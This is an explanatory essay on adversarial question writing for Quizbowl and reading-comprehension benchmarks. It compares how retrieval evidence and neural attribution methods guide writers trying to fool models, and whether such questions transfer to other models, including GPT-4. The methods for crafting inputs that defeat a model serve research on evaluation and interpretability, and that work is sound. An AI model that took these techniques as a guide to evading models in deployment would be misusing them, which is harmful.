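All four systems can also show the stored text they found. With a dense retriever, a writer would lose the exact highlights but could still read the passage and often guess why it matched. Guessing is harder when the passage shares no distinctive words with the question, which is when dense retrieval is most useful.

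### Whether clarity still costs accuracy

In their 2022 survey, Anand and colleagues wrote that building a fully transparent system that performs competitively is challenging, and they found that most proposals were only partly interpretable. They cited a search system that re-ranked documents by features people could understand. Users rated it more interpretable than one that explained a ranking after the fact, but its rankings were worse. *IMRNNs* (2026) still calls the interpretability of dense retrievers a largely unaddressed problem.

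Park and colleagues tried to make the numbers in a dense vector readable. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few "concepts" from a very large set and then approximately rebuilds the original vector from them. A language model read the passages in which each concept was strongest and briefly described what they had in common. A person can then discuss the similarity between a query and a passage in terms of the concepts they share, such as seasons or pregnancy.

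Park and colleagues found that using more concepts per text preserved more of SimLM's retrieval performance but made the concepts less distinct. When the autoencoder used about 32 concepts per text, SimLM's score on MS MARCO fell from 0.411 to 0.328 with the rebuilt vectors. With 128 concepts, it fell only to 0.371. To measure how distinct the concepts were, they gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that shared a concept and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 86% of the time with 32 concepts and 76% with 128.

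People could use the descriptions to predict the retriever's behaviour. In one test, annotators saw a query, two passages and the concepts found in each, and said which passage the retriever would rank higher. The pairs most relevant to an adversarial writer matched the official correct passage, which the retriever had left out of its first 1,000 results, with a passage it had included. On these pairs, annotators predicted the retriever's choice 92% of the time. They could hardly have done this by picking the better answer, so they probably learned something about the retriever's mistakes from the descriptions. Some of those mistakes may have been mild, because Park and colleagues counted every passage except the official answer as wrong.

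Park and colleagues then built a new retrieval system that treated the concepts as words, using an inverted index and a formula adapted from BM25. Each concept's share of the score is again exact. The more accurate version of the system scored 0.368 on MS MARCO, about 10% below SimLM and twice as high as BM25. It also beat the version of SPLADE it was compared with (0.340), though they acknowledge that newer versions of SPLADE are stronger. On this collection, a readable sum sacrifices much less accuracy than it did when BM25 was the only way to get one.

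But the new sum is less useful for editing than the BM25 display, which would show a writer that "Pohl" is the word to change. For the query about the womb, the matching concepts included "Concept of elevation and progress" and "Growth and development in various contexts". These labels suggest a broad topic to avoid, and avoiding it might mean dropping the clue altogether. Even a precise label would not identify which word to change, because a neural network still has to turn the writer's words into concepts.

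To get more specific labels, Cai and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the vector a document would have if it were rewritten as a summary, a statement of its purpose or a set of questions and answers. They then looked for concepts that the query shared with the original document or with any of these versions. For a query about Karl Marx's theory of profit, the older method found "Detailed explanations of concepts", while theirs found "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which would be much more useful to a writer.

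But that concept was active only in the estimated rewritings, not in the original document's vector, which the retriever had scored. To check that their concepts mattered to the real score, Cai and colleagues removed the corresponding parts of the original vector. Similarity to the query fell on all seven collections they tested, and on average it fell further than when they removed the same number of concepts found by the older method. This is good evidence that their concepts, taken as a set, influence the score. It is weaker evidence for any single concept's label, which a language model wrote.

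The method also needs the vectors of both the query and the document, so a writer who can see only a search service's rankings or relevance scores cannot use it.

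## Can attributions do the same job for a neural network?

The neural model in Wallace and colleagues' writing tool was a recurrent network, which reads a question word by word in both directions and updates a running summary after each word. A word can change how the network processes the words around it, so it doesn't contribute a fixed share of the score as it would in BM25. The tool therefore had to estimate each word's importance to decide which words to highlight.

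### Deleting a word, or estimating the deletion

The most direct way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and run the network again. Let x be the question, y the network's answer and f(y | x) the probability that the network gives to that answer. The leave-one-out importance of word i is

importance(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

A large positive score means that the network's confidence in its answer drops sharply when the word is removed. Scoring a question of 107 words, the average length in the adversarial collection, takes 108 runs of the network, and the tool would have to repeat them after every edit. Wallace and colleagues chose a faster approximation.

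The network receives each word as an embedding, which in this case is a list of 300 numbers. Take one word, call its embedding v, hold the other words fixed and treat the probability as a function F(v). The gradient ∇F(v) is another list of 300 numbers, giving the rate at which the probability rises as each number in v increases. If v changes by a small amount d, then

F(v + d) ≈ F(v) + ∇F(v) · d

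where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line near one point. Replacing the whole embedding with zeros means choosing d = −v, which gives

F(v) − F(0) ≈ ∇F(v) · v

The left side is the drop in probability when the word is blanked out. The right side is the score behind the tool's highlights. If an embedding had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the gradient were 0.10 and 0.05, the score would be 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, which predicts a drop of 15 percentage points. Feng, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) that one forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for every word at once.

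The estimate differs from a real deletion because a blank embedding keeps the word's position in the sentence, while deleting the word removes it. The estimate also applies a formula for small changes to a large one, which can be very inaccurate where the model's output is far from linear. Feng and colleagues found that using the approximation led to the same words being removed as testing every deletion. That is encouraging, but they were looking for the least important word, and a writer usually needs to find the most important one.

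### Two clues that each suffice

A small example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose that a network's probability for the right answer depends on two clues, A and B, each equal to 1 if the question contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit:

logit = 4A + 4B − 2

It then converts the logit into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

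| Clues in the question | Logit | Probability | Drop from the full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.998 | – |
| Only one | 2 | 0.881 | 0.12 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 | 0.88 |

With both clues present, the gradient for either one is 4p(1 − p), or about 0.01. Deleting that clue lowers the probability by 0.12, so the gradient is about twelve times too small. Exact leave-one-out gives the correct 0.12 but doesn't show that the two clues together raise the probability by 0.88.

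A writer who edits one word at a time can easily conclude, wrongly, that neither clue matters and that the network must be relying on something else. They delete A, see that the network still gives the right answer, and put A back. Then they delete B and get the same result.

A writer who leaves A out while trying B will do better. Once A is gone, the gradient score for B rises from 0.01 to 0.42, and deleting B lowers the probability by another 0.76. The live highlights could then show B's new importance. But the first edit seems to have achieved nothing in a ranked list of guesses, so the writer has little reason to keep it.

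The tiny scores may look large on the screen. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) divides each word's score by the sentence total before colouring the word. On that scale, A and B would each get half the colour, so the writer would see two bright words and no sign that changing just one of them will fail.

Real text contains this kind of redundancy. The same paper gives the example of a film review that praises the film in four ways. Removing any one of those words has little effect, and the paper's own method may mark nothing as important. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If two agents do the same work, removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit. Testing words in pairs would reveal the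 problem, but a 107-word question has 5,671 pairs, and some answers may depend on three or four clues.

### Integrated gradients and LIME

Other attribution methods use more than the gradient at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though reducing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

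Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, which for text can be a set of all-zero embeddings. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The subscript i refers to one number in the input, so a word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. The scores for all the words add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

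In the two-clue example, each clue gets 0.44, and these add up to the 0.88 drop in probability when both are deleted. The writer now learns that both clues matter a lot. But deleting one lowers the probability by only 0.12, so a writer who reads 0.44 as the effect of a single edit will overestimate what that edit will do. The method also needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each display, while the plain gradient needs one.

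LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only a model's outputs, not its gradients, so a tool can use it on a system whose internals are inaccessible. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a few words to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and presents the words' weights as the explanation.

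Some of the copies lack both clues, so LIME can capture part of their joint effect. In the example, each clue would score between 0.12 and 0.44, depending on how much extra weight LIME gives to nearly complete copies.

| Method | Runs for a 107-word question | Score for each clue in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 108 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times embedding | 1 forward and 1 backward | 0.01 |
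| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | 0.44 |
| LIME | 5,000 in one of its authors' tests | 0.12 to 0.44 |

Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Even three seconds is a noticeable delay for a display that should change as someone types. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that when a model's behaviour is far from linear even near the original input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. But LIME can measure how well its sum fits, so a writing tool could warn the user when the fit is poor.

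LIME has uncovered trigger words like those in Quizbowl. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone trying to fool the classifier would have learned from this explanation to remove "Posting".

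Leave-one-out may be getting faster. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the scores of every word or word fragment in a prompt at once. The number of model runs depends on how accurate the scores must be and doesn't grow with the prompt's length, provided the model's output changes smoothly enough as words fade out. They found signs of this smoothness in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. A faster version would let writers avoid the errors of the plain gradient, but it would still measure one deletion at a time, so each of the two clues would still score 0.12.

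### The question about Huey Long

A writer can follow the attributions and still fail to fool the network, as happened with a question about Huey Long. The draft mentioned that as a senator he supported Paraguay in the Chaco War, believing that Standard Oil was backing Bolivia. Guided by the highlights, the writer replaced this clue with one about Milo Reno and Charles Coughlin, who had endorsed his campaign. The network still answered Huey Long. The writer then replaced a name with the description "a Catholic priest and radio show host", which fits Coughlin. The answer stayed the same, and the writer submitted the question as it stood.

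One possible explanation is that the rest of the question contained several clues that were each enough to identify Long, so disguising one left the others to support the answer. But the highlights may also have marked the wrong words, or the new wording may have pointed to Long as strongly as the old. A network that works with embeddings can treat a description of Coughlin much like his name, especially if older questions about Long described Coughlin in the same way.

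Wallace and colleagues say only that models are not always brittle. Someone with the trained network could test the redundancy explanation by deleting the clues one at a time and then in pairs. If deleting one clue barely changed the probability but deleting a pair made it collapse, the case would resemble the two-clue example. If the probability stayed high with every highlighted word gone, inaccurate highlights would be the more likely explanation.

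### A confident answer to nonsense

Leave-one-out and the gradient estimate both assume that removing an important word lowers a network's confidence. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by removing the unimportant words instead. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the word with the lowest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats this as long as the network's answer stays the same. If the scores reflect each word's importance, the remaining words should be the ones that support the answer.

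One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the accompanying paragraph contained the answer, his Colorado Springs experiments. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the network still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Results like this were common. Reading comprehension questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. Crowdworkers who saw only the reduced questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for those who saw the full ones. Other workers preferred the remaining words to a random selection of the same length only 54% of the time. Feng and colleagues report similar results for Quizbowl, so the problem also applies to the kind of question the writers were composing.

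"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" traces the problem more to the networks than to the attributions. The networks had been trained to be confident on complete inputs, but not to be unsure about fragments. When a question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the first word removed as unimportant, although no person could answer without knowing the team. A display that left "Broncos" unmarked would have described the network correctly. It would also have been useful to an adversarial writer, because the passage also said where the Panthers practised, and a network that ignores the team's name might well give the Broncos' answer to a question about the Panthers.

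A second finding, that removing one seemingly unimportant word can completely change the explanation, is more awkward for someone planning several edits. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing such a word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important, though the prediction hardly changed. A writer therefore can't safely treat one display as a list of words to work through.

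Feng and colleagues made the networks less erratic by training them further to be unsure about reduced inputs. Reading comprehension questions then shrank to 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. A writing tool's builders could retrain their network this way before showing it to anyone, but the writers would then be attacking the retrained network, which might have different weaknesses from the original.

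### Attributions for language models

Large language models have replaced recurrent networks for most purposes, and recent tests disagree about how well attributions explain them.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports some of the best results. It examines 60 language model failures to find why the model preferred the wrong next word to another one. Changing the parts of the input with the highest plain gradient scores fixed 96.7% of the failures. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, reached 100%. An adversarial writer does something similar, but to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mistakes may be easier to overturn than correct answers backed by several clues, so the rate for trivia questions could be much lower.

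*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared standard attribution methods with random scores on two language models, Llama and Mistral. In one test, Huang and Chan blanked out words, choosing high-scoring words more often, and measured how much the model's output changed. They adjusted the scores so that each method blanked out the same expected number of words. Without that adjustment, the comparison can be badly misleading. On a set of film reviews, an older measure rated random scores above the gradient methods in a test of keeping important words, partly because the random scores kept about 80 words and the gradient methods kept about 20.

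Even on equal terms, the gradient methods had a modest advantage. Multiplying the gradient by the input, essentially the method in the Quizbowl tool, averaged 0.878 in the blanking test on one model, compared with 0.779 for random scores. On the other model, it averaged 0.493, compared with 0.499 for random scores. In the test that kept the important words, most methods beat random scores only when they kept more than about half the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words badly or the models needed more context.

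A language model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, and attributing the answer directly to the question can miss the role of those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces influence through them. The method beat direct attribution in all 40 tests on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, by an average of 11%. A writer could use such a trace to find the clue behind a decisive early step, even though that clue may matter little by the time the model states its answer.

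Other evidence suggests that attributions are better at detecting added content than deleted content. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied scores for a language model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that people can often describe. When they inserted a sentiment into a text, the scores identified the affected features fairly well, at 0.79 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. When they deleted one, the result was 0.52. The finding may not carry over to highlights, which score words rather than internal features, but it is relevant because deletion is a large part of what adversarial writers do.

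*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that helps explain the mixed results. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind the model saw in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people make large ones. Deletion methods fail the second because they give the model text with missing words.

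A writer's edits largely avoid both problems because the writer replaces one readable phrase with another and sees the model's actual answer to the new text. A wrong highlight is therefore unlikely to make a failed question look like a success. It is more likely to lead the writer to waste time, spoil a good clue needlessly, or give up.

### Where to edit and what to avoid

Even a perfectly faithful attribution wouldn't show what else a neural network has learned about the clue it marks. If the network recognises Brahms from "Pohl", the attribution can mark the name, but a writer who replaces it with Pohl's post at the Vienna Musikverein has to guess whether the training questions also mentioned the post. With a retrieval system, the writer can read the matching passage and avoid everything in it.

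In Feng and Boyd-Graber's retrieval display, the program found the text that best matched the question, identified the important words in that text, and highlighted the same words in the question. Players could see these highlights with or without the matching passage. The highlights alone gave them roughly what an attribution offers, a set of places to look, while the passage also showed them the old wording.

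Reading old wording is most useful when a writer is paraphrasing. To disguise the phrase "taking of one's own life", the writer needs to know which alternatives the model already recognizes. An attribution scores only the words in the current draft, so the writer has to try the alternatives one by one.

### Finding the training examples behind an answer

Researchers can look for training questions that resemble a new question or that contributed to the network's answer. These questions are the closest neural equivalent of retrieved evidence.

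The simplest approach uses nearest neighbours. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber ran every training example through a network and saved the list of numbers each layer produced. For a new text, they found the 75 saved examples with the most similar numbers at each layer and used those neighbours' labels to make the prediction. Accuracy barely changed: on film reviews, one network scored 86.7% in the usual way and 86.6% with neighbours.

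The share of neighbours that agree with the prediction also gives a new measure of certainty, which can rise or fall when a word is deleted. Highlights based on this measure were more selective, marking an average of 3.7 words in review sentences of about 20 words, compared with 5.3 for the gradient. They were also more sensitive to context. In phrases like "terribly charismatic", the gradient nearly always ranked "terribly" as the strongest sign of a bad review, while the new measure usually ranked several other words ahead of it.

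A writing tool could show the neighbours to the writer, who would again have old questions to read. In this design the neighbours decide the answer, so they would be real evidence. If the network kept its ordinary output layer, they would only be questions that it represents in a similar way. The method might need adjusting for Quizbowl. The answers in the adversarial collection had about 15 training questions each, so a group of 75 neighbours would usually contain many questions with other answers. The method also doesn't explain what the neighbours share with the draft, and two questions may be close because both are about composers.

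Influence functions ask a more ambitious question, namely how the answer would change if a particular example had not been in the training data. Retraining the network without each example in turn would take far too long, so the usual estimate is

influence(d, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is the training example and q is the new question with its answer. L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct output a low probability. The gradients are now with respect to the network's weights, and show how changing the weights would affect the loss on each text. H is a table that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. The score is high when learning from d would also improve performance on q.

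In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a version of this method to a language model with 8 billion parameters and its full training set of 365 million web passages. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, or about 24 trillion numbers in all. At the same compression, the roughly 110,000 questions used to train the second-round Quizbowl network would need only about 7 billion, so storage would hardly be an obstacle.

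The larger difficulty is that influential texts may not help a writer. Chang and colleagues compared their method with BM25 on factual statements. BM25 was better at finding sentences that contained the fact, while the influence method was better at finding sentences that raised the probability of the right answer when the model trained on them once more. Many of these influential sentences never stated the fact and only strengthened the model's general expectations about common names or the type of answer. They may explain the prediction, but a writer looking for a phrase to avoid would learn little from them. Influential sentences and sentences containing the fact overlapped more as the models grew and trained on more text.

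Attribution also gets harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. TRAK, an influence method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method fell from 70% to 45%. Comparing the model's internal representations, a simple form of nearest neighbours, worked poorly throughout. BM25 did well, partly because the questions shared distinctive words with the documents.

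Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the same flattening as in the two-clue example. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct word, so a fact that the model predicts with high probability produces almost no gradient. They replaced the loss with one based on log-odds, which removes the factor, and scored each document by its few most relevant words instead of averaging over all its words. In one difficult setting, these changes raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%.

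The first change could help with word attributions too. In the two-clue example, the logit is the log-odds of the answer, and its gradient is 4 for each clue no matter how confident the network is. A display on that scale would at least show that both clues carry full weight. In a real network, the logit is not a simple sum over clues, so the scores would still be estimates.

Attributions can therefore do part of the job. They can suggest which words to change first, as long as the writer tests each suggestion and keeps edits that seem to have no effect while trying others. They can't reliably show how many edits it will take, and they can't show which other wordings the network has already learned. The writer needs training examples to see those wordings, and the standard methods for finding such examples do worst on facts that many documents repeat, which are the stock clues the Quizbowl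 writers most valued seeing.

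## Does a question written against one system defeat another?

The choice of target model matters less if questions written against a retrieval system also defeat neural networks. Writers can then work with the retrieval system, which shows its evidence, and researchers can use the questions to test other models, even though retrieval is a poor stand-in for neural networks. Otherwise, anyone testing a neural network has to show writers that network, with attributions that are sometimes wrong.

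Adversarially written questions transfer if a system that the writer never saw does worse on them than on ordinary questions. A low score on the adversarial questions alone doesn't prove transfer, because a weak system also gets many ordinary questions wrong.

### Three systems and two rounds

After the first round, Wallace and colleagues tested the new questions on three systems: the retrieval system that the writers had seen, a recurrent network, and a deep averaging network. The deep averaging network averages the embeddings of all the words, ignoring their order, and passes the result through further layers to choose an answer. Both networks were trained on the same collection of about 70,000 questions, which the retrieval system had indexed along with Wikipedia.

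Wallace and colleagues measured each system's accuracy as it received more of the question. At the start, where the clues are hardest, accuracy was at or below 10% on both ordinary and adversarially written questions. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, where most players buzz, accuracy rose much faster on the ordinary questions. The giveaway clues at the end helped the systems with both kinds, but a gap remained. With the full question, the averaging network answered 54.1% of the ordinary questions correctly and 32.4% of the adversarial ones.

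The paper's introduction describes this drop as "as much as 40%", which is relative to the network's original accuracy. The absolute drop was 21.7 percentage points.

Both networks lost more points than the retrieval system, although the writers had seen only the retrieval system's output. Wallace and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that averaging embeddings fails to capture difficult wording, and that neural models may be more sensitive than retrieval systems to questions unlike their training data.

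For the second round, they retrained the systems on about 110,000 questions and added questions written against the recurrent network.

| Target of the writing | Retrieval system | Recurrent network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | Less accurate | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Recurrent network | Largely unaffected | Less accurate | Less accurate |

The averaging network is a useful check because no one wrote questions against it. Its accuracy fell on both sets, so the questions exposed weaknesses beyond those of the system each writer was targeting. The repeated result for questions written against the retrieval system adds less evidence than it seems to, because the second test probably used mostly the same questions. The collection had 807 of these after the first round and has 807 in the final version.

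### The live matches

Wallace and colleagues also used questions aimed at retrieval in a live match against the Studio Ousia system, another opponent the question writers had not seen. The system had beaten a team of expert players 475–200 on unreleased tournament questions in 2017, but it lost 300–30 to a team of national-level players on forty adversarial questions.

The system buzzed much later than it had on ordinary questions, and some of its answers were absurd. After reading an entire question whose answer was the number 450, it named a poem, "The Charge of the Light Brigade". It had a separate network for predicting the type of answer, which should have made this kind of mistake less likely.

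The change in score is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure lost accuracy. Once the human team has answered correctly, the question is over, and the computer gets no credit for an answer it would have found a line later. The two matches also had different human teams. These forty questions had won prizes, so they may have been better than the rest. And because the Studio Ousia system included a retrieval component, its defeat doesn't show how a purely neural system would have done.

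At a second, larger event, seven human teams played retrieval and neural systems on questions written against the recurrent network and won every match. This is weak evidence of transfer, because some of those systems might have lost on ordinary questions too.

### Removing names and adding distractions

The names in the questions may explain why transfer worked in only one direction. The overlap with names in the training questions was 35% for questions written against the retrieval system, 44% for those written against the recurrent network, and 46% for ordinary questions. Matching a rare name adds a lot to a stored text's retrieval score, so the questions written against the network still contained most of the retrieval system's best clues.

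The same figures suggest that questions aimed at retrieval hurt the networks because the retrieval system stored the same questions the networks were trained on. A writer who read a matching passage and avoided its wording was therefore also avoiding wording that the networks had learned from. Attributions for one network don't show a writer which wording to avoid from the text that all three systems shared.

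This explanation fits the averages, but even the questions written against the retrieval system kept about three quarters of the usual overlap in names. To show that the missing names caused the failures, someone would have to check whether the neural networks did worst on the questions that had lost the most names.

Added clues may also have contributed. The phrase "the history of shaving" misled the recurrent network about Tiananmen Square, but additions like this could have little effect on the retrieval system because, under BM25, adding words to a question never lowers a stored text's score. The Tiananmen page still gets its full score from *World Economic Herald*, and a page about razors can outrank it only if the new words raise that page's score by more than the existing gap.

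A neural network has no such protection. In an averaging network, five words added to a twenty-word draft make up a fifth of the average, so the original clue counts for less. A recurrent network updates its running summary after every word, so an odd phrase can weaken the effect of a clue that was enough by itself.

If this explanation is right, the retrieval system should answer correctly when a question adds distractions and fail when it removes names, whichever system the writer was attacking. Wallace and colleagues' published breakdown of tactics can't test this prediction because it covers only questions written against the retrieval system.

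### The strength of the target

The direction of transfer may also depend on how good the target is at the task. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions written against three reading comprehension models of increasing strength. The weakest, BiDAF, was a recurrent network. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, had been pretrained on large amounts of general text. Crowdworkers read a passage, wrote a question about it and marked the correct answer. They then saw the model's answer and tried again if it was right.

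The table gives F1 scores for models trained only on ordinary questions. These models are retrained copies of the ones the workers faced, and each score is an average over ten copies.

| Model answering | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

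Questions written against RoBERTa, the strongest model, also defeated BiDAF, the weakest. BiDAF even scored lower on them than on the questions written against itself. Questions written against BiDAF lowered RoBERTa's score by 22 points, while those written against RoBERTa lowered it by nearly 60. Showing writers BiDAF would therefore have produced a much easier test for RoBERTa.

General difficulty explains part of this pattern. People scored 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa, so writing against a stronger model produced questions that were somewhat harder for everyone. But a five-point difference for people can't account for RoBERTa's fall from 64.3 to 26.7.

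Machine-written questions show a similar pattern. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), questions generated to defeat strong language models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were generally also hard for weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception. It did well on standard benchmarks, but on a test of whether models make consistent forecasts, questions written against it were unusually easy for other models. The researchers suspected that o1-mini was a poor forecaster. If they are right, how well questions transfer depends on the target's ability at the specific task rather than its general ability.

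This may also apply to Quizbowl, where Feng and Boyd-Graber had found that linear models matched or beat neural ones. If the retrieval system was the stronger player, the asymmetry in the second round could have arisen for the same reason as the one in *Beat the AI*, whatever the writers saw on their screens. Questions written against a stronger neural network might then have lowered the retrieval system's accuracy too.

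### Transfer to a copy of the same model

A question that defeats one model may not defeat even a retrained copy of that model. Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that the original model had failed, then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Retrained copies of BiDAF answered 12% of the questions exactly right, copies of BERT 19% and copies of RoBERTa 16%, because those questions had exploited accidents of one training run.

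A retrieval system has no random starting values. Anyone who builds the same index with the same settings gets the same answers, so a question that defeats the system today will defeat an identical copy later. This repeatability is an advantage of targeting a retrieval system, separate from the readability of its evidence.

The original target also tends to do unusually badly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined ANLI, a collection of human-written sentence pairs in which the model had to decide how the two sentences were related. The first of its three rounds targeted BERT, and the other two targeted RoBERTa. On those later rounds, most models did no better than guessing, and RoBERTa did markedly worse. A model can score below chance this way because the writers were collecting examples it got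 wrong.

Phang and colleagues therefore advised researchers not to judge a collection's difficulty by the score of the model its writers attacked. They had few human-written collections to compare and considered their conclusions about them tentative. The advice is still relevant to Quizbowl, where the drop in the averaging network's score is better evidence of general difficulty than any drop in the retrieval system's score on questions written against it.

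A question can also defeat every model because it is ambiguous or has a wrong official answer. Such a question will seem to transfer perfectly. When Phang and colleagues used strong models to filter existing test examples, keeping only those that were hard for the models, human annotators had often disagreed on the examples that remained.

### What the two rounds cannot separate

Wallace and colleagues' two sets of questions were written under conditions that differed in several ways. The writers saw text matches for one set and attributions for the other, which may have led them to edit different words. The systems also gave different guesses, so even a writer who ignored the highlights would have kept whatever edits happened to defeat the system on the screen.

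The sets also differ in their writers and their answers. Someone who enjoys obscure jokes will write more clues like "the history of shaving", whichever system they are writing against. Some answers may be easier to describe without names. With only 406 questions written against the network, a few prolific writers could have influenced the result considerably.

In the second round, questions written with one complete set-up carried over to more systems than questions written with another, but this doesn't show that retrieved evidence produces better transfer than attributions. *Beat the AI* makes that conclusion even riskier, because transfer there was lopsided even though all the workers used the same kind of display and saw no interpretations.

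### Transfer to language models

More recent Quizbowl questions written against weaker language models also work against stronger ones, at least in part. For *GRACE* (2025), Sung, Fleisig and colleagues hired experienced writers and editors to produce 243 questions against OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Writers saw the model's guess and confidence after each sentence. Their instructions were to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, while making sure that most people could answer by the end.

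Sung and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two stronger models from the same company.

| Share of clues revealed | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 40% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| 60% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| 80% | 40.4% | 42.9% |
| 100% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

The questions average about five sentences, so the 60% mark falls roughly where the second-to-last sentence begins. If the writers followed their instructions, GPT-3.5 was still wrong on nearly every question at that point, while GPT-4 was right on about three in ten. The seven in ten that GPT-4 missed are an upper limit on transfer, because it would also have missed some ordinary questions that early.

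On the older questions from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy with the same share of clues. The two collections had different writers and editors, so the target model is only one possible reason for the gap. The older questions had also been public for years, and GPT-4's training data may have included some of them. But the gap is also what we would expect from the explanation based on shared text. A writer who avoided material in the retrieval system's stored questions also avoided most of what the 2018 networks had learned about an answer, but only a small part of what GPT-4's training data contained about it.

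Some kinds of difficulty have lasted longer than the individual questions. One *GRACE* question mentioned Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 wrongly answered "Zora Neale Hurston". The recurrent network had made the same kind of mistake when it answered "Martin Luther King Jr." to the clue about the Lincoln Memorial. Both models named the person most strongly associated with the words in the clue, but the question asked about someone less directly connected to them.

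Names still help models, too. Sung and colleagues found that the models were best calibrated on questions containing proper nouns closely tied to the answer, even obscure ones such as the protein TRF2 in a question about telomeres. The models had trouble when a writer described a work instead of giving its title, as in a question about the music of Maurice Ravel. In 2018, the retrieval display had encouraged writers to replace names with descriptions, and writers seem to have kept doing so after that system was no longer in use.

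*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly earlier project with even weaker targets. In a spring 2023 contest, writers worked against two retrieval methods and two small language models, DistilBERT and T5. After editing and filtering, 182 questions remained. The researchers estimated how likely skilled people and the better models in a group of ten, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, were to answer each question correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate for people was higher by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.09 for the questions from Wallace and colleagues. Questions written against old, simple systems can therefore still be harder for much stronger models than for people, though careful editing may be much of the reason.

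How far a question transfers also depends on the system built around a model. Gor and colleagues ran tournaments in which the AI partners varied widely in accuracy on the same adversarially written questions. Some partners made a single call to a language model, while others made up to four calls to find an answer, check it and estimate their confidence. A question that defeats a model answering in one call may not defeat the same model when a second step checks its answer.

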